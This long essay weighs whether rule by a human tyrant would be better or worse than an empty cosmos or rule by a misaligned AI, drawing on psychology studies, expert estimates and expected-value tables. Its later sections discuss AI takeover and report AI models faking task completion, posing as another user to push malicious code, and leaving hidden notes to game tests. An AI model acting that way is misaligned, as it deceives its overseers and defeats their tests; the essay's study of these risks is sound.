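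A ruler could stay as vicious as ever and still leave a good cosmos if they had few victims. The argument therefore depends more on whether cruelty grows with the resources available for it than on whether power makes people kind.

### Cruelty for its own sake

Thane Ruthenis, whose comment supplied the idea that a selfish ruler would mothball the cosmos, replied that many people enjoy terrorising others, as well as being admired or obeyed. A ruler like that would want some subjects to be afraid, as an end in itself. Another commenter argued that methods can become goals, so someone who had practised ruthlessness for decades would defend it after it had stopped being useful. A third doubted that a dictator's skills can be separated from the dictator's character. On this account, Stalin's paranoia was his way of preventing palace coups.

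Habryka expects reflection to work against such habits, because people get bored, imagine other lives they might have led, and lose confidence in preferences they acquired by accident. He also argues that so few people reach the top of a large country that the contest must select mostly for competence, leaving little room to select for cruelty. He would place the leader in his example at around the 90th percentile for evil, and he thinks much of the belief in more extreme evil comes from the way nations always describe their enemies.

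Ordinary organisations provide some evidence on this. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, combined 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. This fits Habryka's view, but an office is a poor model of a violent struggle for control of a state, where a willingness to kill colleagues may be a large advantage.

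The historical evidence, though limited, is less comforting. One commenter noted that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal after the checks on their power disappeared, the opposite of what we'd expect if insecurity caused their brutality. But even a dictator with no visible rivals has reason to fear hidden ones, and no ruler has ever had the complete security that Habryka imagines. Hereditary monarchs may come closer. One participant in the wider debate looked informally at some who had been under little pressure, and judged that about half ruled well while the rest served the nobles around them. This is weak evidence, partly because kings have long encouraged the story that bad advisers misled them.

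### What psychologists have measured

Psychopathy is a mixture of callousness, manipulation, shallow emotion and impulsiveness. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. A ruler who merely lacks concern for others has no reason to create victims, but a sadist does.

Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled studies covering 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 per cent of the general population are psychopathic. The estimate fell to 1.2 per cent when they included only studies that used the standard clinical checklist. That gap supports Habryka's complaint that psychopathy is poorly defined. He doubts that anyone cares about nobody at all, since most traits in biology lie on a spectrum. The neuroscientist Steven Byrnes pointed out that this spectrum runs from compassion through indifference to pleasure in someone's distress, so some people could still be at the bad end.

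Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus tested directly for sadism in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). They offered 71 people a choice of unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or putting a hand in ice water. Killing the bugs meant dropping them, with names like Muffin, into a machine that made a crunching noise, although a hidden barrier kept them safe. Nineteen chose to kill the bugs, and people who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to do so. In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. People high in several dark traits did this when it was easy, but only sadism predicted whether people would do a boring task first to get the chance.

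That last result is the most relevant because it shows people making a small sacrifice for the chance to hurt a stranger who has done nothing to them. David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian found a similar motive across eight studies with 2,255 participants, in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (2019). Sadistic people enjoyed aggression during the act, and their enjoyment depended on believing that the target suffered, but their mood got worse afterwards. A person who learned this about themselves might lose interest in cruelty or might keep being cruel to regain the enjoyment.

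One of Habryka's readers suggested that sadists may only want a feeling, and would be just as happy to get it without a victim, much as people who watch films for fun stop when the fun stops. Caring for one's children is different, since parents keep doing it when it is miserable. Habryka rejected the suggestion, although it would have helped his case, because the same reasoning would turn every wish into a wish for the feeling of having it granted. Chester and colleagues' result doesn't settle the matter, because a convincing puppet might fool a sadist in a laboratory but wouldn't fool a ruler who knew everything.

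Callousness may be easier to change than sadism. Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched films of one hand caressing, hurting or pushing away another. The offenders showed less activity in regions that are also active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, much of the difference disappeared. So at least some psychopaths seem able to empathise when they try, though a ruler with absolute power might never have a reason to do so.

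These studies are good evidence that some people enjoy cruelty for its own sake, but they don't show on what scale a sadist would pursue it. None of them measured what anyone would want after centuries of thought, or with the resources of a galaxy.

### Would the victims multiply?

One of Habryka's critics expects sadism to grow like any other taste. People who love art don't want their descendants to be content with the paintings that already exist, and someone who loved cruelty might likewise find beauty and variety in it, look for new forms of it and want friends to share the pleasure. Habryka agrees that such a ruler would be a much harder case. But he thinks such people are very rare, even among powerful leaders of authoritarian states, and gave about a 3 per cent chance that the leader in his example is one.

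Another commenter described hatred as a compulsion. A person obsessed with Bob would torture him as badly as possible and then be furious that he wasn't suffering even more. Once Bob was in as much pain as one mind can feel, the hater could add to it only by making more Bobs, and no number of them would be enough. Habryka sees this as a malfunction that few people would endorse on calm reflection. The commenter answered that the hater would realize calm reflection might let Bob go free, and would therefore reflect only in ways that guaranteed Bob's punishment.

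Habryka argues that a ruler who wants slaves or worshippers would get hollow ones, with no capacity to suffer, because only someone who cared about other people's suffering in all its depth would bother to create the real thing. Another objection is that, by the same reasoning, a ruler who wants cheerful company could be satisfied with hollow companions. Applied consistently, the argument removes much of the flourishing along with the suffering, and leaves something rather like the mothballed cosmos. The wish for children is some reason to treat the two differently, since most parents want a real child and not an imitation. However, most people who want revenge also want it on a real enemy, which weakens that reason.

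Sadists who think on a cosmic scale may dominate the calculation even if they are rare. Suppose that, with probability p, the ruler would devote half of the cosmos to suffering and leave the rest idle, and would otherwise create the half-good cosmos. If the suffering half and the good half would each be used as efficiently as possible, then on the linear view the gamble is as good as an empty cosmos when the exchange rate is (1 − p)/p.

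| Chance that the ruler is a sadist on a cosmic scale | Exchange rate at which the gamble equals an empty cosmos |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 3% | about 32 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |

At Habryka's 3 per cent, a person who weighs happiness and suffering equally should readily accept the gamble, while a person with an exchange rate of 100 should prefer the empty cosmos. Guesses about people in general vary widely. One participant in the wider debate thought that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and another guessed that between 5 and 50 per cent would value other people's suffering for its own sake. Neither had data to support their figure, and the figure for rulers could differ from both.

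### The ruler who doesn't care

A reader who replied to Habryka was more worried about indifference than sadism. An indifferent ruler needn't be a psychopath. Most people today care little about the animals they eat, and a ruler might keep that attitude towards some group of beings while becoming cleverer in every other way. Habryka asked why anyone would make lots of beings they didn't care about. The reader answered that efficiency, ignorance, aesthetic taste or curiosity could each be enough.

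The ideal-cow argument is convincing for food, because producing meat doesn't require a mind. It is less convincing for labour and computation. If the most efficient way to build flexible intelligence turns out to include something like frustration or fear, then optimising the software would preserve the suffering. A curious ruler might also run detailed simulations of past wars, and the simulated soldiers would have to feel fear for the simulations to be accurate.

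Wild nature is the hardest case for the argument. A ruler might want a billion planets covered with real forests and savannahs, with parasites, starvation and animals eating one another alive. No engineer could remove the suffering without spoiling the authenticity the ruler wanted. The ruler would not be acting out of sadism, and many admirers of nature would call the result beautiful.

Habryka's other defence is that a tiny amount of concern would be enough to prevent suffering. The reader objected that this holds only when prevention requires equally little sacrifice and no other motive opposes it. A ruler willing to give up a millionth of all resources to spare other beings pain would give up 20,000 galaxies, far more than anyone would need to make one small zone of activity painless. But if the ruler's computers filled the cosmos and painless software needed 1 per cent more energy than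 the ordinary kind, switching to it would take 200 million galaxies, and the ruler would refuse.

Today even dictators need reasonably healthy and educated workers, which limits how badly they can treat a population. Another commenter pointed out that this limit disappears once machines do all the work. A group the ruler cared about slightly could still be extremely rich, since even a tiny share of the cosmos is enormous wealth, but a group the ruler didn't care about might starve. That would be a terrible crime, but it would push the distant future towards emptiness rather than endless misery.

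An indifferent ruler could spread suffering over far more galaxies than a sadist, but the suffering would be less concentrated. If wild ecosystems covered a tenth of the cosmos and produced suffering a thousandth as efficiently as machinery built to cause it, the total would match that of a sadist who filled 0.01 per cent of the cosmos with such machinery. Nobody knows whether the true ratio is close to a thousandth.

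### A tenth of a second of torture

The same reader held that preventing the eternal torture of thousands of people matters more than creating any amount of good elsewhere. Habryka called this position very confused. He asked the reader to imagine a life that is wonderful almost all the time but includes 100 milliseconds of torture once every 10,000 years. Most people would surely choose that life over no life at all.

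Ten thousand years last about 3.16 × 10^11 seconds, so the fraction of time spent in torture is

0.1 ÷ (3.16 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^−13,

or about three parts in ten trillion. If we simply add up moments, the life is worth living at any exchange rate below roughly three trillion. Habryka described it as 99.99999999 per cent great, which would actually allow about 32 seconds of torture every 10,000 years, but this slip makes no difference to the argument. He added that the real proportion of suffering would probably be smaller still. With ten thousand victims among 10^32 people, it would be equivalent to a tenth of a second every thirty billion billion years or so.

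Habryka needs further assumptions to get from this life to a cosmos in which Bob suffers forever, and the reader named three. One is that long torture differs from a tenth of a second of torture only in length. A century of torture contains about 32 billion tenths of a second. Someone who experienced one of them every 10,000 years would take 316 trillion years to get through them all. But much of what makes torture terrible, such as dread, exhaustion and despair, takes longer than a tenth of a second to develop, and it isn't clear that a person would even notice a pain that brief.

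Another assumption is that goodness is separable across time, so that the value of each moment doesn't depend on the moments around it. Someone who thinks the shape of a life matters will deny this. They could regard scattered flashes of agony as trivial, but an unbroken century of it as a ruined life.

The last of the three is separability across people. In Habryka's example, whoever suffers the flash also gets the ten thousand wonderful years. In Bob's case, those years all go to strangers. Anyone who thinks joy makes up for misery only within a single life will therefore judge the two cases differently.

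The example seems to refute the view that even an instant of extreme pain outweighs every possible happiness. It has much less force against someone who puts the threshold at a whole life of torture. That person isn't confused, though their view has other problems, including the series of slightly better lives that causes trouble for any threshold.

Another of Habryka's critics would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows. But if everyone already alive chose to risk being the victim for the sake of the paradise, the critic would accept their choice, particularly if anyone could opt out. This view combines a strong aversion to torture with a version of the person-affecting idea that merely possible people have no claim to be born.

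### Would the ruler ever reflect?

Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Habryka's essay, thought it more likely that the ruler would never go through the process. People dislike changing their minds, and they may ignore advisers who tell them things that sound strange, contradict their convictions or imply that they are bad. A ruler like that might not even bother to send probes to other galaxies.

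Habryka found it hard to picture a ruler staying the same for centuries or millennia, and argued that it would take work. Few people want to become less intelligent, and a capable leader already knows the value of being clever and well informed. Such a leader would also have all that time to improve at a comfortable pace.

That may be true of intelligence, but a ruler could become vastly more intelligent without reconsidering any moral belief. Better memory and faster thinking help people get what they want, whatever it is. One critic argued that clearing the plaque from an ageing brain or taking drugs that improve concentration would not suddenly make the ruler compassionate. Stefan Torges similarly wrote that "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming" in a November 2026 piece for Forethought about how long a period of collective moral reflection would need to last.

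A ruler might also prevent reflection on purpose, because any change in their values is a loss by their current standards. For the same reason, most people would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, and religious believers might guard against losing their faith. A more cautious ruler could store a copy of their present self and let it veto any large change. This would protect them from going mad, but the old self could also stop them from becoming kinder. Still, it would be odd for someone who expects to learn a great deal to fix their opinions permanently, and a good adviser would warn against it.

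The advisers might not be good. Dictators tend to surround themselves with flatterers, and companies could build AI systems that flatter. In Habryka's scenario, the ruler's AI serves the ruler's deeper interests, so flattery would be a fault. But a ruler who has spent decades among sycophants may still be bad at hearing honest advice. The problem could be worse for narcissists. One commenter expected them to find self-examination painful and to seek ever more extravagant sources of praise while believing they were growing wiser.

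Some readers were more hopeful. One suggested that a lot of malice comes from feeling unsafe, or from a sense of worth that depends on others doing badly, and that greater security and self-understanding would end it. Contemplative traditions have tried to bring about such changes for thousands of years, with some success among people who wanted to change, but we have almost no evidence about people who didn't.

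### What exactly is the process?

Habryka's conclusion depends on what a person's coherent extrapolated volition is, and nobody has defined it precisely. According to LessWrong's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea for AI systems that would act in people's best interests instead of following their literal instructions. The full definition also asks what a group of people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Extrapolating a tyrant alone leaves out the condition of growing up together with the victims. Some readers objected to applying the term to one person because "coherent" mainly describes the result of combining many people's wishes.

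Many procedures fit the description, and they could give different results for the same person. Suppose someone values the feeling of heat in the mouth, then learns that temperature and spiciness are separate. They might then value temperature, spiciness, both or neither, and all four are consistent with what they valued before. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on the idea used "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable in this way.

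The order of events may matter too. A racist dictator who first learned the truth about economics and history might find that the group they hated never caused the harms they blamed on it. If the same dictator first gained the power to edit their own mind, they might protect the hatred before discovering that it was groundless. Considering every possible order would avoid favouring one by accident, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each result.

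One commenter who had worked on such procedures told Habryka that they all amount to running a simulation for a long time, and that a person inside one might go insane or develop aims no human would recognise. Habryka replied that this would be a fault in the procedure, not a reason to expect a dictator's results to be worse than anyone else's. His reply is fair when comparing people, but it helps less when the alternative is an empty cosmos, because a faulty procedure could produce something far worse than nothing. However, critics who predict galaxies full of torture rely on the same undefined process as Habryka.

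Including more people doesn't automatically make the outcome safer. In one proposed version, a delegate for each person's values bargains with the others. A delegate for someone who wants to hurt people has unusual influence, because the other delegates will give up a great deal to prevent the harm. This problem went unnoticed for years before Yudkowsky added a description of it in 2023.

### Malevolent leaders and fanatical ones

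*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, examines how dangerous personalities gain power. They define malevolence as high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, which tend to occur together. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had many of these traits, and that such people are overrepresented among leaders because they seek power eagerly and compete for it without scruple. Advanced technology could let such a leader rule permanently. Among other measures, Althaus and Baumann recommend developing tests for malevolence that a clever manipulator can't cheat, because questionnaires depend on honest answers.

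Althaus's later posts describe a different danger, ideological fanaticism. Fanatics are absolutely certain of a doctrine, divide the world into the righteous and the wicked, and support violence for the doctrine. They may love their families, take no pleasure in pain, and still believe that unbelievers deserve to suffer forever. A commenter on *Managing risks while trying to do good* made a similar point about political movements, arguing that many of the worst things in history were done by people who sincerely meant to do good and largely achieved what they set out to do.

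Habryka strongly disliked these posts. They count more than 500 million people as fanatics, including 200 to 250 million Christians, using support for ideological violence as a proxy. But they describe a fanatic as someone who defends a doctrine at all costs and can't be reformed. Habryka thinks that nearly everyone in the count would mellow if the people around them changed, and that the description therefore fits fewer than one in a thousand of them. Defenders replied that the posts describe an extreme type but also count milder cases. They added that the total matters less than whether a few fanatics get control of a state, and that a movement in power can keep the people around its members from changing.

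Habryka also argues that a mind so devoted to one vision would lose the competition for power, because people who ignore reality do badly in it. The Khmer Rouge complicate this claim. They ruled Cambodia for less than four years and caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people in pursuit of a perfect peasant society. Their regime did collapse quickly, but only after it provoked a war with a stronger neighbour, and a ruler of the whole cosmos would have no neighbours.

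What a fanatic would want after learning everything depends on why they believe in punishment. Someone who wants sinners in hell only because God commands it should lose the wish on discovering that there is no God. Ruthenis suggested that the wish could instead become part of the person's picture of a just world and outlive the belief that produced it. Another commenter thought the belief might never be challenged, because a ruler with total control over the universe is close to being a god. If that ruler already thinks a god is allowed to send people to hell, learning the facts won't contradict their beliefs, and they will have the means to build the hell.

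## Is rule by a human tyrant better or worse than rule by a misaligned AI?

An AI might one day seize control of the future for itself, or a person might use obedient AI systems to seize it. Many people who worry about both assume that the AI would leave the cosmos empty and that the person would rule it badly. If they are right, which takeover is worse depends on whether a cosmos ruled by a tyrant is better or worse than an empty one.

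The assumption about AI comes from a common argument that AI threatens humanity's survival. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out this argument in order to criticise it. One premise is that a superhuman AI would probably want outcomes "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". Developers can't yet specify human goals precisely, and goals merely similar to ours might lead to a future with almost nothing we value. Developers could also easily build a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those they intended, because goals that would be disastrous in the long run can be useful for a while.

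### A scale with the empty universe as a dividing line

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sorted possible futures into seven grades. The last column of the table gives Soares's rough probability of each grade for our part of the universe if humanity somehow never built superintelligence.

| Grade | Meaning | Probability |
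|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | Nearly all the attainable value | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Well short of that, but still wonderful | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as a cosmos full of fairly happy present-day lives | 21% |
| Conscious "meh" | No worse than an empty universe, with plenty of experience | 15% |
| Unconscious "meh" | No worse than an empty universe, with little or no experience | 42% |
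| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as possible | under 0.5% |

These figures mix three kinds of ruler. Soares estimated that, without superintelligence, humanity had only a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of the region. He gave evolved aliens a 50 per cent chance of controlling it and misaligned AI systems built by aliens the other 30 per cent. He called the numbers unstable and off-the-cuff.

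Soares also considered humans who do build superintelligence, but only those who have solved every problem in aiming it at what people would ideally want. Their future is excellent almost by definition, so we can learn little from this case about a tyrant who aims the same technology at their own goals.

Soares expected rule by a misaligned AI to lead to a future without experience. He gave about a 90 per cent chance that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. He argued that steering the world doesn't require a mind that feels anything. For example, a time machine that produced random actions and restarted history unless a chosen result occurred would reach that result despite any opposition, without thinking. Soares suspected that human consciousness came from accidents of our evolution that AI training is unlikely to repeat.

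Evolved aliens would have more in common with us than a misaligned AI would. Animals that depend on one another, and can't calculate whether each favour will benefit them, may come to care about others in general. Soares guessed that a random alien species, if it got whatever it would want on reflection, would produce something much better than an empty universe, though far less valuable than what humans would produce. He expected misaligned AI to do far worse than the aliens. But he put the odds at two or three to one against many advanced species being conscious.

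Having more in common with us doesn't always make a ruler better. Soares thought conscious aliens were the most likely non-human source of both the best and the worst futures, because they might care about the same things we do but want the opposite. A human tyrant has even more in common with us, so by this reasoning a tyrant's rule could fall almost anywhere between the best and worst futures, while a misaligned AI's would usually fall near the middle.

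Soares rounded the chance of a strong dystopia to zero for every kind of ruler. This is harmless if the worst future is about as bad as the best is good. But if someone values the best future at 1 and the worst at −10,000, a 0.1 per cent chance of the worst would outweigh the certainty of the best ten times over.

### Would an AI's cosmos contain any joy?

If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly predicts that a feature of today's minds, such as happiness, will probably survive into the distant future only if something powerful wants it there. Humans would presumably choose to keep joy and people who care about one another, but an AI might not.

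Soares and Yudkowsky think a superintelligence is even less likely to value happy experiences than to value consciousness of any kind. But they wouldn't be shocked if one did, because pleasure may be a crude solution to a problem many kinds of mind face, which is less plausible for something like humour. Such an AI might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure. They would consider this a tragedy compared with a future of people living full and varied lives. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure would call those brains hedonium and rank this future close to the best feasible one. So whether an AI-run cosmos could be good depends partly on which ethical view is right.

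An AI might also care slightly about people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, could leave an AI about as concerned for us as we would be for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. We probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them took almost no effort, but we wouldn't give them most of the galaxies. If humanity kept a billionth of the reachable cosmos and the AI left the rest without conscious experience, this future would be barely better than an empty cosmos on a linear view, but could be close to the best possible on a view with a low ceiling on value.

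### The case against the human

Tom Davidson leans towards thinking a human tyrant would be worse, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note published to start a discussion. Davidson first argues that people's everyday conduct falls far short of their own moral standards, whereas the AI systems of early 2025 seemed humble, patient, honest and kind.

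This is because humans and AI systems have been rewarded differently for behaving badly. Evolution favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and selfishness still often pays off within a lifetime. Developers can watch an AI system throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour. They also reward kindness and open-mindedness far more often than any parent could. They will sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, particularly once systems are clever enough to trick them, but no one was steering evolution away from rewarding it.

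Davidson saw that this might not last, because developers were likely to train AIs more and more on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as writing software. Such training rewards drives like making steady progress, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with mostly those drives might waste much of the cosmos, though Davidson expected it to create a lot of value if it also had some training in kindness. One remedy would be to train software-writing systems in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers they had to treat well. That might make them less likely to seize power, and better rulers if they did.

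Davidson also gives competence a lot of weight. Any AI able to take over the world would be extremely capable. A human ruler could mishandle a threat or a dangerous technology and ruin the future by accident, although one who followed good AI advice would avoid this.

### What a takeover would reveal

The people and AI systems that seize power aren't average ones. If an AI seized power, its training must have failed at least in part. Most people like friendship, love and games, but we know much less about what future AI systems will value. An AI's values could therefore be much further from what we expect than a person's, for better or worse. This means the worst AI rulers could be worse than the worst human tyrants, even if AI rulers were better on average.

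Suppose we score values so that people average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1, with a standard deviation of 3. Both follow a normal distribution, and only those who score below −1 seize power. The average score of those who seize power is then

μ − (σ × λ),

where μ is the average for the whole group, σ is its standard deviation, and λ is how many standard deviations below the group's average the typical power-seizer falls. Here λ is about 1.53 for people and 1.27 for AI systems. People who seize power average −1.5, and AI systems that seize power average −2.8. The AI systems started out better by 1 and end up worse by 1.3.

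But Forethought's note argues that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term aims than on their respect for rules and other people's freedom. An AI might take over to bring about a wonderful future. Its developers would have failed to make it accept correction, but may have succeeded in giving it good values. Let ρ be the correlation between restraint and good values. If the same fractions as before seize power, but they are the least restrained rather than those with the worst values, the average becomes μ − (ρ × σ × λ).

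| Correlation between restraint and good values | Average human who seizes power | Average AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

With these invented numbers, the AI is better if the correlation is below about 0.44. The correlation could differ between people and AI systems, and Davidson's argument suggests it is higher for people, because those willing to seize the world are likely to be self-obsessed and callous. If it were 1 for people and 0.2 for AI systems, the average AI that seized power would score 0.2 and the average human −1.5.

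Davidson also thinks people are more likely than AI systems to be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that cared only about something incomprehensible to us would not want to torture anyone. This is a problem for any single score from evil to saintly, because an AI with alien goals is very far from good without being evil. Its empty cosmos scores 0 on the scale of gambles, while a sadist's cosmos scores below 0. Like Habryka, Davidson accepts that some of a ruler's cruelty might stop once they were secure.

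### Replies to Davidson

Many readers thought Davidson was too quick to dismiss the possibility of alien values. Davidson had argued that the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and machines learn, so an AI would probably care about things we recognise. One reader answered that AI systems often learn goals their developers never intended. For example, an image system meant to identify tumours learned to identify the rulers that doctors often photograph beside them. Researchers could work out what had gone wrong in that case, but a much more capable system might pursue something that nobody would recognise or value.

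Another reader questioned whether good behaviour in training is evidence of good values, since a system clever enough to plan a takeover would behave kindly until it had the chance, whatever it wanted. Whether a takeover is further bad news then depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, most systems have decent values, and one that seizes power may well have them too. If it is hard, almost all systems had worthless goals from the start, and the takeover only confirms that developers went ahead anyway.

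Some readers thought that people could recover more easily from a human takeover than from an AI takeover, because tyrants can change their minds and may die. Someone replied that a tyrant with a superintelligent adviser would ask it how to stay in power, and might become immortal. Readers also disagreed about whether the tyrant would keep other people alive. Most human desires involve other people, including the desire to frighten them. But a ruler could replace everyone with artificial companions that were funnier, more attractive and more loyal. Whether that cosmos was empty would depend on whether the companions felt anything.

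A more hopeful reply is that the tyrant could easily do good. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence could ask it for plans to make the world better for people and pick one. Anyone with slightly more goodwill than malice might then produce an excellent future. If so, a person's ruthlessness in seizing power is weaker evidence about how they would use it.

### How have AI systems behaved since?

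By the summer of 2026, there was much more evidence about Davidson's claim that AI systems behave well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the claim in an interview with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Patel's best evidence for it was a series of audits by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The audits give a model the chance to misbehave, such as by cheating on a coding task or copying itself out of the company's control. Overall, the models became less willing to misbehave, though not every new model did better than the last. This happened even though Anthropic was probably doing far more of the automated training that worried Davidson. Greenblatt replied that the models could probably tell they were being tested.

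Greenblatt found AI systems less honest to work with than people. They were more likely to claim that they had finished a task when they hadn't, or to hide how badly they had done it. Patel suggested that this was a lack of ability, since a teenager given work that was too hard would also bluff. Greenblatt thought an honest system would admit that it was struggling. The problem was worst on tasks at the limit of what the systems could do, since they had no need to cheat on easy ones.

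Some incidents were more serious. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos a hacking exercise and access to the internet. As Greenblatt understood it, Mythos tried to slip malicious code into an outside software project, and when the person running the project rejected it, Mythos opened a second account and posed as another user who needed the change. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that models inside the company had broken into a piece of software and used it to leave one another notes that would help them do well on tests. The company took more than a month to notice.

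Greenblatt had predicted that misbehaviour would become rarer but more extreme, as developers trained against the cases they caught. The prediction was roughly right, except that OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 Sol model showed that several kinds of misbehaviour were more common than in the previous model. Punishing a system for cheating can teach it not to cheat, or to cheat only where nobody will find out. Patel compared this to raising children, who mostly do learn to behave. Greenblatt answered that children are born with social instincts, and that AI systems go through far more training that could teach them how to get away with things.

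This evidence counts more against Davidson's claim that AI systems are honest than against the claim that they are kind. In these incidents, the models deceived people to succeed at a task, and nothing suggests that they aimed to make anybody suffer. Greenblatt described how such a habit could grow until an AI took over to guarantee itself high scores. That AI would have no use for people, happy or miserable, so its cosmos would probably be empty.

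Patel and Greenblatt also discussed how obedient AI models should be. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude describes a model that cares about doing good, whereas OpenAI's public approach is for its models to carry out their users' wishes within certain limits. Greenblatt worried that a model with long-term values of its own might seek power to serve them. But rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, delay or tell the press. A perfectly obedient model would remove that check. Making AI more obedient may therefore reduce the risk of AI takeover while increasing the risk of human takeover.

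### When the ranking changes

Suppose that an AI that seized power would create the half-good cosmos with probability w, and would otherwise leave the cosmos empty. As before, the tyrant would devote half of the cosmos to suffering with probability p, and would otherwise create the half-good cosmos. On the linear view, with exchange rate r and resources used as efficiently as possible, the AI's cosmos has an expected value of 0.5 × w, and the tyrant's has an expected value of 0.5 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × p × r. AI takeover is better when

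w > 1 − p × (1 + r).

The table shows how large w has to be for the two takeovers to be equally good. Where the entry is "any", AI takeover is better even if it always leaves the cosmos empty.

| Chance that the tyrant causes suffering on this scale | Exchange rate 1 | Exchange rate 10 | Exchange rate 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 89% | any |
| 3% | 94% | 67% | any |
| 10% | 80% | any | any |

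A person who weighs happiness and suffering equally should prefer the tyrant unless AI values are very likely to produce something good, but someone with an exchange rate of 100 should prefer the AI even if the tyrant has only a 1 per cent chance of being a sadist on a cosmic scale. A participant in one online debate guessed that a cosmos under an AI that had seized power would have 10 to 30 per cent of its value under human control. If w is 20 per cent and p is Habryka's 3 per cent, the AI is better at exchange rates above about 26.

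These figures assume that an AI would never cause suffering on a large scale. If it would devote half of the cosmos to suffering with probability q, AI takeover is better when

w > 1 − p − (p − q) × r.

At an exchange rate of 100, with p at 3 per cent and q at 1 per cent, the AI is better even if it never creates anything good. If q is also 3 per cent, the AI cannot be better, because it would need more than a 97 per cent chance of creating the half-good cosmos, and the two chances would then add up to more than 100 per cent. For people with high exchange rates, the ranking therefore depends almost entirely on which ruler is more likely to cause suffering. A partly successful attempt to give an AI human values could raise both w and q, because an AI that cares about nothing human has little reason to make anyone happy or miserable.

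## What happens if good and bad actors divide the cosmos between them?

Perhaps no person or AI will control everything. Several countries, companies or AI systems could send out ships at about the same time and keep whatever they reach. Some might build good societies, others might use their galaxies for things of no value, and a few might be cruel. The value of such a cosmos depends on who gets what at the start, how long the borders last, and whether the owners trade with or threaten one another.

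### Why an early division could last

Territory is "defence-dominant" if holding it takes much less effort than seizing it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) notes that castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found new weapons. If civilisations had already invented everything worth inventing, no new weapons would appear, so an advantage for defenders at that stage could be permanent.

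The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) considered how a war might go between two such civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. The attackers could combine the power of many stars into a laser beam that, on Millidge's figures, could break the Earth apart in about a millisecond. It would arrive without warning because nothing travels faster than light. But the attackers would see the target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit after such a delay, but a habitat that sometimes changes course at random could be almost anywhere.

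Projectiles could steer towards a moving habitat as they got closer. But even at nine-tenths of the speed of light, they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch. Defenders with good telescopes could blind their sensors with lasers and nudge them off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. An invasion fleet would also have to slow down, probably by firing its engines towards the defenders for thousands of years.

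Millidge concludes that attacking a well-prepared galaxy would use up more resources than the attackers could gain. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them by leaving its neighbours alone. The exception is an attacker with an ideological motive, which matters here because decent neighbours might fight a ruinous war to stop torture throughout a galaxy, though they would probably fail. Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that such attackers might achieve their aim through negotiation or trade, using far fewer resources.

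Borders within a galaxy may be less secure. When the delay is years or centuries, lasers are much more dangerous, and Millidge gives defenders only a small advantage. A few early wars would probably leave most galaxies with a single owner. Forethought thinks defenders could have the advantage even in single star systems, partly because they could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers came for. But to be hard to hit, a civilisation must spread its people and computers across moving habitats, which use energy less efficiently than a dense settlement around a star and take longer to exchange messages.

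If borders do last, the way people first allocate star systems could matter for billions of years. Under a rule of "finders keepers", whoever was most powerful when settlement began would keep almost everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and even a carefully designed procedure could rest on mistaken principles. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one.

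### Between empty and ideal

A divided cosmos can have almost any value. If the people who make the best use of resources hold 30 per cent of the cosmos and everyone else wastes their share, then on a linear view the future is worth 0.3 of what it would be if those people held everything. Forethought uses this point against the idea that futures are either excellent or nearly worthless. Slightly increasing the share held by people with good values when settlement begins would therefore slightly raise the expected value of the future, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

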